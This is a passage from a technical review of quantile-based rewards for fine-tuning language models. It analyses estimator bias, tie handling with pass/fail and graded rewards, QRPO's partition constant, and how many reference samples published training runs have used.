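E[ e^(tF̂) ] = ( 1 − F + F·e^(t/K) )^K

For t = 10 and a median answer, the expected estimate is 13 per cent above the true value at K = 100, the setting in their experiments, and 3.3 times the true value at K = 10. The relative bias is roughly e^(t²F(1−F)/(2K)) − 1, so doubling the steepness t requires four times as many samples to keep the bias the same. Their worst-of-4 transform, −e^(−10F), has the same relative bias at the median.

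The figure for a median answer overstates the practical effect, because e^(10F) is only 148 at the median but ranges from 1 to about 22,000. The bias never exceeds 2 per cent of that range at K = 100. At K = 10 it peaks at about 15 per cent, near F = 0.89.

Even the larger bias amounts to using a less steep transform. At K = 10, the best possible answer's average transformed reward is 45 times a median answer's, compared with 148 times under the exact transform. A transform of about e^(7.6F) would give the same ratio as K = 10. In experiments at K = 100, Balashankar and colleagues found that both e^(5F) and e^(10F) outperformed the competing methods for best-of-2, best-of-4 and best-of-32, so the results do not seem to depend on the exact steepness. The extra noise at small K is probably a bigger concern than the bias.

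Using a random number of samples removes the bias here too. The method draws a number M from a Poisson distribution with mean 10, compares the answer with M fresh reference samples, and gives a reward of 1 if none of them scores higher and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is e^(−10(1−F)), which is e^(10F) up to a constant factor. The signal is very sparse, however, since a median answer would earn the reward about once in 150 attempts.

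### Powers and counting subsets

The best-of-N distribution weights each answer by F^(N−1), so a larger N makes it more sensitive to errors in the estimated quantile, as Sessa and colleagues warn. Their summarisation experiments include N = 8 with 16 samples per prompt. At those settings, the mean of F̂⁷ is 2.7 times the true F⁷ for a median answer and 14 per cent too high at F = 0.9. The power arises when a policy fits the estimated log quantiles of individual answers, because the optimal policy exponentiates the reward. Neither BOND nor vBoN computes it directly.

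Sessa and colleagues give this sensitivity as one reason for repeatedly training towards best-of-2 instead of training towards a large N in one step. For best-of-2 the power is 1, so F̂ itself is an unbiased estimate of the weight.

Higher powers also have unbiased estimates. F^m is the probability that m fresh reference answers all score no higher than the answer being judged. A trainer can therefore go through every subset of m reference samples and find the share in which the answer matches or beats all m:

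C(c, m) / C(K, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If an answer beats seven of ten samples, the estimate of F² is 21/45, or 0.467, while squaring F̂ gives 0.49.

The same device is standard in evaluating models on code and mathematics, where pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Evaluators estimate it from n attempts by averaging over all subsets of size k. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, extend this to training by deriving unbiased estimates of the gradients of pass@k and of its counterpart for continuous rewards, the expected maximum reward over k answers (max@k). They also prove that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists when n is smaller than k. The same limit applies to powers of F, so 200 reference samples cannot give an unbiased estimate of F^511, although Amini and colleagues try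 values of N up to 512.

Having just enough samples is not much better, because there are few subsets to average over, which raises the variance. Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 9B on mathematics problems with n = 16 attempts each. Optimising pass@8 gave a pass@16 of 48.4 per cent on test problems. An earlier method that sets k equal to n, and so optimises pass@16 itself, reached 44.8 per cent. They attribute the gap to the higher variance at k = n.

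Another drawback for quantiles is that the subset estimate is zero whenever the answer beats fewer than m samples, which happens 23 per cent of the time for a median answer when K = 16 and m = 7. Taking its logarithm would therefore produce more infinite values than before. The estimate suits methods that use the power itself as the reward, such as training for best-of-N win rates. If the trained policy and the reference policy each answer by best-of-4, the trained policy's best answer wins with probability F⁴. A trainer could give each of the policy's answers the subset estimate of F⁴ and then apply the max@4 gradient of Walder and Karkhanis. All the answers share the same reference samples, so the best answer has the highest estimate, and the gradient of the best-of-4 win rate is unbiased if the reference samples are fresh. This method needs at least four answers from each policy per prompt,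 but it doesn't require a search for a suitable transform.

Two later papers extend the gradient estimates. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) derives the same max@k estimate in a different way and adapts it to off-policy samples. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) changes the estimate so that the advantage (the reward signal left after subtracting a baseline) averages zero, which is meant to make training more stable.

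### QRPO's constant at small K

QRPO uses F̂ without any transform, yet an exponential enters through its partition function. The constant Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1) assumes that the rewards of reference answers are uniform on [0, 1]. That is true of F, but F̂ is coarser. A fresh reference answer is equally likely to take any rank among itself and the K samples, so F̂ takes the K + 1 values 0, 1/K, …, 1 with equal probability. The partition function for that distribution is

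Z_K = ( 1 + e^(1/(Kβ)) + e^(2/(Kβ)) + … + e^(1/β) ) / (K + 1)

Z_K is larger than Z because the discrete distribution puts more weight on the extreme value 1. At β = 0.1, the differences are as follows.

| K | β log Z_K − β log Z | Average sum of target probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 1.2 |

The last column is the sum of the probabilities that QRPO's targets assign to all possible answers to a prompt, which should be 1. With one reference sample, the sum is five times that, and a model that fitted the targets on its few training answers would raise the probabilities of those answers too far. At β = 0.003 and K = 3, the offset in reward units is only 0.013, but dividing it by β and exponentiating gives a factor of 83.

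As described earlier, the squared loss lets a model average over noisy targets. Such a model learns a policy based on F, for which QRPO's uniform constant is still exactly right. Z_K would be right only for a model that memorised every F̂. Matrenok and colleagues justify the squared loss by saying that the noise in the target is probably close to normal. This cannot hold at K = 1, where the target takes only two values, but the averaging argument does not depend on normal noise.

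The offset therefore matters only when the samples are stored and the model memorises individual targets. If the model averages over targets instead, replacing Z with Z_K as a precaution would create the opposite error, making every target too low. Matrenok and colleagues provide a partition function for discrete rewards, but it is meant for reward functions with only a few possible values, not for coarse estimates of a continuous reward.

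### Training answers in their own reference set

The averaging argument requires F̂ to be unbiased. As shown earlier, F̂ is biased when an answer stays in its own reference set, which raises the mean estimate to F + (1 − F)/K. The upward shift is largest for bad answers, so it compresses the scale. At β = 0.1 and K = 3, the mean estimate for such an answer reaches QRPO's threshold of 0.77 if its true quantile is above 0.65, so 35 per cent of reference answers qualify instead of 23 per cent. At K = 20 the share is 24 per cent, so the error is negligible.

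The direction of the bias depends on how the trainer counts ties. vBoN counts only strictly lower scores, so a response's comparison with itself counts as a loss and the mean estimate falls to (K − 1)F/K. InfAlign counts each tie as half a win, which pulls every estimate slightly towards 0.5.

Leaving the answer out removes the bias. Walder and Karkhanis do the same for baselines. For ordinary rewards, subtracting the average reward of the other answers introduces no bias. In max@k training, however, each answer's transformed reward depends on the whole group, so the average over the others still depends on the answer's own score. The two therefore recompute the other answers' transformed rewards without that answer before averaging them.

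If all K reference samples also serve as training answers, leaving each one out gives them the estimates 0, 1/(K − 1), …, 1, each exactly once when there are no ties. The estimates are then rescaled ranks, and the offset in QRPO's constant is the one for K − 1 samples. With a logarithmic reward, however, including an answer in its own estimate helps because the estimate can then never be zero. Including it alongside K other samples gives (c + 1)/(K + 1), which is add-one smoothing.

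## Ties, coarse scores and pass/fail rewards

Two answers with different scores get the same estimated quantile when no reference sample falls between them, but a larger sample eventually separates them. If their scores are equal, more samples can't separate them, because each sample's score is above, below or equal to both.

Exact ties are uncommon when a reward model outputs a real number, apart from those caused by rounding. They are normal when the reward records whether a program passes its tests, whether a mathematical answer is correct, or which grade from 1 to 10 a language model gave. With such rewards, F is no longer uniform under the reference policy, because uniformity requires continuous scores. This affects the best-of-N formula, QRPO's constant and the interpretation of F as a win rate.

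### Three ways to count a tie

Let F_< be the share of reference answers that score strictly lower than y, while F is still the share that score no higher than y. F − F_< is then the share with the same score as y. Under the tie rules mentioned earlier, vBoN estimates F_<, BOND and QRPO estimate F, and InfAlign estimates the mid-rank, the average of F_< and F.

Take a pass/fail reward and a prompt on which the reference policy passes 30 per cent of the time. The definitions give these values:

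| Convention | Fail | Pass | Mean under the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (F_<) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| No-worse-than (F) | 0.7 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Mid-rank | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

More reference samples bring each estimate closer to its own row, so the three conventions never converge.

The strict and no-worse-than means miss one half by half the probability that two reference answers tie, which is 0.58 here. That probability varies with the prompt, so both means do too. The mid-rank mean is one half on every prompt, because two independent reference answers are equally likely to win. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show more generally that any policy's average mid-rank equals its win rate over the reference policy, with a tie counted as half a win. The average of F is instead the probability of a win or a draw,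 so on this prompt an untrained policy would seem to "win" 79 per cent of the time. (One of their worked examples has a misprint. For outcomes with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, their definition gives mid-ranks of 0.15, 0.6 and 0.95, while the paper prints 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95.)

For training, the gap between a pass and a fail matters more than the mean. If the reference policy passes with probability p, the gap is 1 − p under the strict convention, p under no-worse-than, and always one half under mid-rank. The optimal policy of the KL-penalised objective multiplies the odds of passing by e^(gap/β). Its pass rates at β = 0.1 are as follows:

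| Reference pass rate | Strict | No-worse-than | Mid-rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.7% | 2.4% | 75% |
| 30% | 99.8% | 90% | 98% |
| 90% | 96% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

The first row shows a serious weakness of the no-worse-than convention, which is that the policy learns least from the prompts on which a success would be most informative. When 98 per cent of reference answers fail, a failing answer has a quantile of 0.98 and a passing answer has a quantile of 1, so passing adds almost nothing. With 20 reference samples, there is also a 67 per cent chance that none of them passes, in which case a failure and a success both get an estimate of 1.

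The strict convention has the opposite emphasis, but it gives a failing answer a true quantile of 0, so the log quantile is minus infinity no matter how many samples the trainer draws. Smoothing makes the log quantile finite, but its value then depends mainly on K.

Mid-rank gives the same gap between passing and failing answers on hard and easy prompts, and that gap has no sampling error. If m of the K reference samples fail, a failing answer gets m/(2K) and a passing answer gets 1/2 + m/(2K), so the gap is one half even at K = 1. The reference samples therefore add nothing for a policy-gradient method that subtracts a per-prompt baseline, because it would make the same update, up to a factor of two, with the raw 0 or 1 as its reward.

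They matter again once the trainer applies a nonlinear transform. If the transform is e^(10F), with F computed from mid-ranks, the gap between the transformed rewards for a pass and a fail is about 80 times as large on a prompt with a 2 per cent reference pass rate as on one with a 90 per cent rate.

### Breaking ties at random

A trainer can also remove ties. Sessa and colleagues assume in their derivation that no two answers tie, and note that any strict ordering can break ties that do occur. A fixed ordering, such as an alphabetical one, would reward a meaningless feature that the policy could learn. To avoid this, the trainer can attach a random number to each answer, including the reference samples, and compare these numbers whenever two scores are equal.

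On the prompt with a 30 per cent pass rate, failing answers then get quantiles spread evenly between 0 and 0.7, and passing answers get quantiles spread evenly between 0.7 and 1. Together the quantiles are uniform on [0, 1], so QRPO's constant for continuous scores is correct again. The average quantile within each group is that group's mid-rank.

Random tie-breaking adds noise that more reference samples do not reduce. Tie-breaking alone gives the quantile of a failing answer a standard deviation of 0.20, twice the sampling error of F̂ at K = 20. In QRPO with β = 0.1, an error of that size changes the target probability by a factor of about 7.5. Drawing new random numbers each time training visits an answer lets the noise average out, but a model that averages it out learns the mid-rank. Mid-ranks are not uniformly distributed, so QRPO's constant would be slightly too large, at 0.77 instead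 of 0.73 in reward units. Random tie-breaking is therefore hard to recommend for pass/fail rewards, though it does little harm when only a few answers tie.

### Best-of-N when scores tie

The formula for the best-of-N distribution given earlier, N · π_ref · F^(N−1), holds only for continuous scores. Sessa and colleagues derive the exact version:

π_BoN(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · F^(N−1) · ( 1 + q + q² + … + q^(N−1) ),  where q = F_< / F

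The bracketed factor corrects for collisions, which under their assumption of a strict ordering means drawing the same answer more than once. The formula remains correct when different answers share a score, as long as best-of-N chooses at random among tied winners. The probability that the best of N draws has y's score is F^N − F_<^N, because no draw may score higher than y and at least one must match its score. Splitting this probability among the tied answers in proportion to π_ref gives the formula above.

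The correction factor lies between 1 and N. It is 1 for the worst answers, where F_< = 0, and close to N for a good answer that few others tie with. As a reward for the KL-penalised objective, the exact formula becomes

log F + (1/(N − 1)) · log( 1 + q + … + q^(N−1) )

where the second term is at most log N/(N − 1). That bound is 0.46 for N = 4 and 0.05 for N = 100. The decline is less reassuring than it looks, because the matching β is 1/(N − 1) and shrinks too. In the log-probabilities of the target policy, the correction can still be as large as log N.

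Sessa and colleagues dropped this term because it had little effect, as one would expect on their summarisation task, where a reward model scores long texts and exact ties should be rare. Without ties, the factor is close to N for nearly every answer, so it nearly cancels when the probabilities are normalised.

The handling of ties matters a great deal with pass/fail rewards. On the prompt with a 30 per cent pass rate, best-of-4 passes 76 per cent of the time. A policy trained to the optimum on log F alone, with the matching β, would pass 56 per cent of the time. Replacing F with the mid-rank gives 86 per cent, and replacing it with F_< gives 100 per cent. Only the full formula reproduces best-of-N. It needs no extra reference samples, since the same K scores give estimates of both F and F_<.

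Beirami and colleagues work out when the continuous formulas are accurate enough. Let δ be the probability of the most likely answer under the reference policy. The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference policy, log N − (N − 1)/N, is an upper bound that exceeds the true value by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. The win rate formula, N/(N + 1), is also an upper bound, too high by at most (N − 1)δ/2. The KL formula is therefore close when N²δ is far below 1, and the win rate formula is close when Nδ is far below 1.

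The bounds assume that every answer has its own score. With tied scores, the same bounds apply if δ is the share of reference answers at the most common score, because best-of-N does not change the proportions of answers within a score. For a pass/fail reward, δ is at least one half, so the bounds guarantee nothing. On the prompt where 30 per cent of reference answers pass, with N = 4, the true divergence is 0.45 and the formula gives 0.64. The true win rate is 0.73 and the formula gives 0.80.

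The formula's error in estimating the divergence can grow without limit as N increases. In Beirami and colleagues' simplest example, the model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula keeps rising with N, and the win rate approaches 0.75 instead of 1. The formula can also be loose for real prompts, as it already was at N ≈ 20 for "What is the capital of France?", which leaves the Gemma 9B model few plausible answers. They chose this prompt as one of four to illustrate different behaviour, so it does not show how common the problem is.

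### QRPO's constant for rewards with few values

QRPO's usual constant Z is an integral over uniform quantiles. For rewards with only a few possible values, Matrenok and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over score levels:

Z(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ · exp( Fᵢ / β )

Here pᵢ is the share of reference answers at level i, and Fᵢ is the share at level i or below. The trainer estimates both by counting reference samples, so Z now varies with the prompt. They advise using the sum when the reward has fewer than about ten possible values. For rewards with more values, they expect the continuous constant to be a decent approximation, and using it avoids estimating the pᵢ.

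For the 30 per cent prompt at β = 0.1, the sum is

Z = 0.7 · e^7 + 0.3 · e^10 ≈ 7,376

so β log Z is 0.89. The continuous constant gives 0.77, which is too low by 0.12. That looks small on a scale from 0 to 1, but dividing by β and exponentiating turns it into a factor of 3.3. With the continuous constant, QRPO's target makes each passing answer ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Passing answers already had a combined probability of 0.3, so no policy can reach that target.

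The error is worse on hard prompts. If the reference policy passes less than 23 per cent of the time, a failing answer has F above 0.77, and QRPO raises its probability. At a pass rate of 2 per cent, the target for a failing answer is about eight times its reference probability. The discrete constant prevents this because it always lies between the values for failing and passing. Averaging over noisy targets removes the similar offset that small K causes with continuous scores, but it does not remove this error. With pass/fail rewards, F itself is discrete, so the error remains even with unlimited samples.

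The number of levels is only a rough guide to when the discrete formula is needed. Suppose that a share w of reference answers has the top score and the other scores are spread out. With the continuous constant, QRPO's target probabilities then sum to

w/β + e^(−w/β)

instead of 1. What counts is therefore the share of answers tied at the top, relative to β. A reward with ten equally common levels gives a sum of about 1.6 at β = 0.1 and about 10 at β = 0.01. Ties among poor answers hardly matter, because those answers contribute almost nothing to Z.

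This could have mattered in Matrenok and colleagues' coding experiment. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,600 programming problems from LeetCode, a site for coding practice. The reward was the share of test cases a program passed, with 20 to 100 tests per problem, and they treated it as continuous. They didn't use a pass/fail reward because the problem statements often leave edge cases unspecified, so a sound program could fail one test out of a hundred and get 0. Another reason was that the theory behind QRPO's usual constant assumes continuous rewards.

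With 20 reference samples per problem, QRPO reached an average test pass rate of 32.7 per cent, up from 20.9 per cent for the initial model. DPO reached 30.2 per cent, REBEL (which fits differences in reward between two answers) reached 26.1 per cent, and SimPO (a variant of DPO) reached 22.3 per cent. QRPO's lead over DPO is about two reported standard deviations, which reflect variation from repeated sampling of the trained models but not from repeated training runs.

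A reward with up to 101 values can still have many ties at the top, since correct programs all score exactly 1. The experiment used β between 0.003 and 0.03. If 10 per cent of reference programs for a problem pass every test, the targets at β = 0.01 sum to about 10. QRPO's good result suggests that it tolerates some error of this kind. Matrenok and colleagues left the pass/fail version, with its discrete constant, to future work.

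Their comparison of noise levels, described earlier, left out discrete rewards, where quantiles may have no advantage, judging by the 30 per cent prompt. With K = 20 and β = 0.1, the error in the estimated target log-probability has a standard deviation of about 1.2 for a failing answer and 0.2 for a passing one. If a trainer instead keeps the raw reward of 0 or 1, estimates its partition function from the same 20 samples, and adjusts β so that the optimal policy is the same, the standard deviation is about 0.3 for both answers. The argument for quantiles was that rare, very high scores dominate the raw partition function, but a pass/fail reward has no such scores. The raw estimate is unreliable when successes are so rare that the sample may contain none, as on the 2 per cent prompt.

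### Noisy grades from 1 to 10

Many open-ended tasks have no test suite, so trainers ask a language model to grade each answer, often from 1 to 10. Ties are then frequent, and the same answer can get a different grade when the model grades it again. Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, measured this variation with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the grader. They used a smaller model to generate eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and had the grader score every answer 16 times. Kendall's W measures how consistently the repeated gradings rank the eight answers, from 0 for no consistency to 1 for perfect agreement. Its median was 0.614. For some answers, the standard deviation of the grades reached about 4.5 points.

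Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the answers were nearly equal in quality, since all eight came from one model and the average grade depended mainly on the prompt. But similar quality can't explain a standard deviation of 4.5 on a ten-point scale, which means that the grader gave the same text both very low and very high grades.

Additional reference samples only partly reduce this noise. They average out errors in the reference grades, but the answer being judged still has a single grade. If the grader gives it a 2 but would usually give it an 8, the estimated quantile will be low at any K. Grading the answer several times and averaging the grades reduces this error, and it also breaks many ties in an informative way.

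Patel and colleagues propose a remedy that needs less compute, called ordinal decomposition. They split each grade into yes/no questions about whether it is at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 10. For each question, they compare an answer with the others in its group, using the normalisation of GRPO or a related method called MaxRL, and then add up the results. The group consists of eight answers from the policy in training, so the method needs no reference samples. Like an empirical quantile, it uses the share of answers that reach each grade, but it weights the grades differently. With a pass/fail reward, only one question remains, and the method reduces to ordinary GRPO or MaxRL.

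Suppose eight answers deserve grades of 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8, but the grader gives one of the 7s a 1. This error triples the standard deviation of the grades. GRPO divides by that standard deviation, so the advantage of an 8 over a 6 falls by 66 per cent. Under ordinal decomposition with equal weights, it falls by only 5 per cent, because the error barely changes the shares of answers that reach 7 and 8. Quantiles computed within the group are nearly as robust, and the advantage falls by 17 per cent.

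The misgraded answer, by contrast, fails every question, and the decomposition with equal weights penalises it heavily. A quantile limits that penalty because no answer can rank below last. One of Patel and colleagues' two weighting schemes also reduces the penalty, by giving less weight to grades below the group's median.

They trained two models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and evaluated them on factual grounding, general chat and instruction following. Average scores rose by 1.2 to 3.3 per cent relative to GRPO or MaxRL. The largest single gain was 14.8 per cent, from 0.142 to 0.163 on factual grounding. Instruction following got slightly worse for the larger model with MaxRL. The differences are small, and the results table has no error bars.

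Patel and colleagues graded each answer up to 32 times and used the most common grade. MaxRL's win rate in chat rose from 53.2 per cent with one grading to 54.6 per cent with 16, its best result. Ordinal decomposition reached 57.2 per cent with one grading and 59.8 per cent with 32. Changing how the trainer used the grades therefore helped more than repeating the grading. However, the most common grade is still one of only ten levels, so the experiment does not show what averaging would have achieved. It also did not include a quantile reward.

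### Quantile baselines are a different quantity

Some work on pass/fail rewards uses the word "quantile" differently. So far, an answer's reward quantile has meant the rank of its score. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "quantile" for the reward value at a chosen position in the group, such as the value 40 per cent of the way up the sorted list.

Wu and colleagues subtract this value from each reward as the baseline, instead of the group's mean reward. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a position of 40 per cent, the baseline is 0 if at most 60 per cent of the group's answers are correct, and 1 otherwise. Answers whose reward equals the baseline get an advantage of zero, so the policy learns only from correct answers on harder prompts and only from wrong answers on easier ones. In their runs, about 80 per cent of answers had zero advantage.

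The aim is to stabilise the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are. Wu and colleagues found that with a mean baseline, answers with negative advantages made entropy surge early in training, after which performance stalled. Their baseline improved single-attempt accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons across three mathematics competitions and four training recipes. The largest gain was from 39.7 to 48.2 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for school students.

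Subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the average policy-gradient update, so the benefit presumably comes from the finite groups and from clipping, which limits the size of each update. The ablations are consistent with this. With looser clipping, most of the gain came from ignoring failures on hard prompts, and with tighter clipping, from ignoring successes on easy ones.

With pass/fail rewards, the reward at the chosen quantile is either 0 or 1, so a quantile baseline jumps between them when the observed success rate crosses 60 per cent. On a prompt whose true success rate is close to 60 per cent, sampling error alone determines at each step whether the policy learns from its successes or its failures.

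## How many reference samples training has needed in experiments

Published training runs have used from 1 to 200 reference samples per prompt. Most experiments used one fixed number. Matrenok et al. and Amini et al. trained the same model with different values of K, which tests more directly how many samples training needs. More samples generally helped, but how much depended heavily on which answers the model trained on.

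### Training runs with different K

Matrenok and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained only on demonstrations. Their prompts came from Magpie-Air, a set of about 98,000 synthetic instructions, and they scored answers with ArmoRM, an open reward model. They trained the model with QRPO for one pass over the data, varying the number of stored reference scores per prompt and the KL penalty β. They measured the average ArmoRM score of the trained model's answers to held-out prompts.

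The experiment used two kinds of training answers, offline and off-policy. The offline answers came with the dataset. A stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote five answers to each prompt, and the dataset keeps the two with the highest and lowest ArmoRM scores. QRPO training used both. The off-policy answers came from the reference policy.

Reward rose steadily with the number of reference samples, K, when training used off-policy answers, but with offline answers one or three samples did nearly as well as many. At β = 0.1, off-policy training overtook offline training with relatively few reference samples and kept improving as K grew. At β = 0.003, offline training gave the highest reward in the experiment, and off-policy training needed a large K to come close.

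The error bars understate the uncertainty about the effect of K. They show the spread over three seeds, but Matrenok and colleagues explain that they lacked the resources to repeat training, so the seeds appear to cover only the sampling of answers from the finished models. The error bars leave out the variation from drawing new reference samples, which would have produced a somewhat different model, especially at K = 1. For each run, the researchers also kept the best of five checkpoints on validation prompts, which hides any late decline in a noisy run.

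Amini and colleagues did repeat training, with three random seeds, but on a much smaller problem. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier's probability as the reward and best-of-10 as the target. Rewards and win rates generally improved with K, and K = 32 stayed competitive with larger values. Preparing the estimates at K = 32 took ten minutes on one A100 GPU. If that covered all 5,000 training prompts, the model wrote 160,000 short reviews in that time, and 200 samples per prompt would have taken about an hour. Sampling was fast enough that they had little reason to use fewer samples, and they used 200 per prompt in their main experiments.

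Matrenok and colleagues, by contrast, used few reference samples per prompt in their main comparison, with K = 1 for Magpie-Air and K = 3 for UltraFeedback, a chat dataset with answers from many different models. QRPO still scored higher than SimPO and DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of a GPT-4 version and corrects for length. The Llama model trained on Magpie-Air won 50.6 per cent of the time with QRPO, 49.2 per cent with SimPO and 47.7 per cent with DPO. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 49.8 per cent for QRPO, 47.0 for SimPO and 39.4 for DPO.

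### Why one sample was enough on offline data

Matrenok and colleagues suggest that the offline answers score so high that they lie in the sparse upper tail of the reference scores, where extra samples add little precision. Taken literally, this would mean we could learn almost nothing about quantile estimation from the experiment, because if almost every offline answer beats almost every reference answer, the estimates are close to 1 at any K.

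Their measurements show that this can be true of at most half the answers. In an offline preference dataset that they do not name, the preferred answers have an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45, which puts many of the rejected answers well inside the reference distribution, where the estimate is noisiest. The dataset is probably Magpie-Air, since UltraFeedback's preferred answers are weaker, and fine-tuning the Llama model on them lowered its average reward from 0.129 to 0.122.

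Suppose the preferred answers have the same distribution as the best of ten reference answers, whose average quantile is 10/11, or 0.91. The share of preferred answers that beat all K reference samples is then 10/(10 + K), which is 91 per cent at K = 1, 33 per cent at K = 20 and 9 per cent at K = 100. A larger K would therefore separate many preferred answers that a single reference sample leaves tied.

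With one sample, the estimates barely distinguish better preferred answers from worse ones. Under the same assumption, the variance of the sampling error is 11 times the variance of the true quantiles within the preferred group. The large gap between preferred and rejected answers is much easier to detect. The QRPO experiments used batches of 128 pairs. At K = 1, the average estimated gap in a batch of that size would be 0.46, with a standard deviation of about 0.05.

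The form of the loss also helps when reference samples are few. Early in training, the push on an answer's probability is proportional to F̂ minus the threshold β log Z, so its average does not depend on the number of reference samples, K. At β = 0.003, the threshold is 0.98 and the average push is −0.07 for preferred answers and −0.53 for rejected ones. In training, the probabilities of both groups fell at values of β from 0.0001 to 0.01. At β = 0.1, where the threshold of 0.77 lies between the two groups' average F̂, the preferred answers gained probability and the rejected ones lost it.

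So the offline result probably reflects an easy distinction more than a precise estimate. The DPO results support this, since DPO learns only which answer in a pair is better and uses no quantiles. The Llama model started at a reward of 0.152 and reached 0.190 with DPO on the offline answers and 0.188 with QRPO at K = 1. When the model was first fine-tuned further on the preferred answers, QRPO reached 0.197 and DPO reached 0.194.

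### A rough check with more similar answers

If this explanation is right, a small K should do more harm when the training answers are closer together in quality. The main QRPO results allow a rough check, because Matrenok and colleagues also trained on off-policy answers with the same small K. They drew six answers per prompt from the model before training, then kept the best and worst in some runs and a random pair in others.

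For answers drawn at random from the reference policy, the variance of the sampling error is 2/K times the variance of the true quantiles, so at K = 1 it is twice as large. For the best and worst of six answers, the ratio is only 0.75/K because their true quantiles are far apart. Sampling error should therefore affect random pairs most.

The table compares QRPO with DPO, which ranks each pair with the reward model and needs no reference samples. Each entry is QRPO's test reward minus DPO's, averaged over a Llama and a Mistral model, each with and without the extra fine-tuning.

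| Training answers | Magpie-Air, K = 1 | UltraFeedback, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline pairs | 0.000 | +0.003 |
| Best and worst of six | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| Random pair | −0.008 | −0.007 |

The order is as expected on both datasets. The differences are not trivial compared with the best models' gains of about 0.01 to 0.05 over their starting points. The worst failures came from the Mistral model on random pairs from UltraFeedback, where QRPO's best checkpoint was the starting model, with or without the extra fine-tuning. DPO improved the model on the same kind of data.

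This evidence is at most suggestive, because QRPO and DPO differ in much more than their use of reference samples. The QRPO chat runs also tried only values of β up to 0.003, which may be poorly suited to off-policy answers. Without the extra fine-tuning, the Llama model did slightly better with QRPO than with DPO on random pairs from UltraFeedback. On Magpie-Air, length-corrected rewards give the same order but much smaller gaps. Still, the pattern agrees with the scaling experiment, in which only the off-policy runs clearly benefited from a larger K.

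### Testing the estimated curve instead of the trained model

Amini and colleagues also tried to choose K without training, by checking when the estimated quantile function stops changing. They plotted its logarithm for three film-review prompts, using between 10 and 600 samples. The curves hardly changed after 200 samples. For a prompt with a negative opening, where most scores are near the bottom of the scale, 100 were enough.

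Their larger test was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison described earlier, in which every prompt's curve passed at K = 250 when compared with one from 600 samples. A pass means little, because a small sample can pass while its curve is badly wrong. By the standard large-sample formula, the test rejects at the 5 per cent level only when the two curves differ somewhere by more than the following amounts:

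| K, compared with 600 samples | Smallest gap that fails the test | Average gap among failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The gaps in the last column, reported by Amini and colleagues, are just above the cutoffs. With five samples, about 94 per cent of prompts passed, but a prompt can pass at that sample size even with an error of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 250 samples, the cutoff is still 0.10.

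The tests may explain why the paper uses 200 samples, but they do not show that training needs that many. Its training runs suggest that fewer are enough. Models trained with K = 32 were still competitive, even though the DKW bound at that sample size is 0.24.

### Numbers chosen without a comparison

The other values of K in use come from experiments that fixed K in advance or from practical constraints. The table lists the main settings and the reward each method computes from its comparisons.

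| Training run | K | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| QRPO, Magpie-Air chat | 1 | F̂ |
| J-BOND, Gemma chat models | 2, fresh at every step | penalty for losing to both |
| QRPO, UltraFeedback chat | 3 | F̂ |
| BOND, news summaries | 16 | F̂ or its logarithm |
| QRPO, LeetCode | 20 | F̂ |
| InfAlign-CTRL, dialogue and summaries | 100 | F̂ or an exponential of it |
| vBoN, film reviews and summaries | 200 | based on log F̂ |

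Sessa and colleagues trained T5 models, an older family of language models, to summarise news articles. They used 16 reference samples per prompt in training and 32 in evaluation. They describe counting as very effective even with a limited number of samples, but they kept 16 for every target from best-of-4 to best-of-16, and saturation would become common at the upper end of that range. A policy that has reached best-of-N quality beats all K reference samples with probability N/(N + K). With K = 16, that is a third of its answers at N = 8 and half at N = 16.

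J-BOND cuts the number of reference samples to two per prompt because generating answers is the main bottleneck when training on fresh samples. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, it gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than a standard policy-gradient method at four penalty strengths. Google also used J-BOND to fine-tune several released models, including Gemma 1.1, so two noisy comparisons per prompt were enough for models that people used. It is unclear how much the quantile signal contributed, because J-BOND also directly imitates the better of the two reference answers.

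Balashankar and colleagues used K = 100 for helpfulness, harmlessness and summarisation, and kept it fixed in their main experiments while varying β and the transform. Choosing K cautiously makes sense when the transform is steep. If the reward is e^(10F̂) and answers are drawn from the reference policy, the variance of the sampling error at K = 100 is 5.6 per cent of the variance of the true reward. Only 35 samples would be needed for the same ratio if the reward were F̂.

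In the LeetCode experiment, Matrenok and colleagues also used the 20 reference samples for each problem as training answers, grouped into ten pairs, so they didn't need to generate extra samples. The bias from this reuse is negligible at K = 20.

### What makes the required number larger or smaller

Much of the spread between 1 and 200 comes from how far errors can average out across prompts. For random reference answers, sampling error raises the variance of the training targets by a factor of 1 + 2/K compared with exact quantiles:

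| K | Variance of F̂ relative to exact quantiles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.02 |

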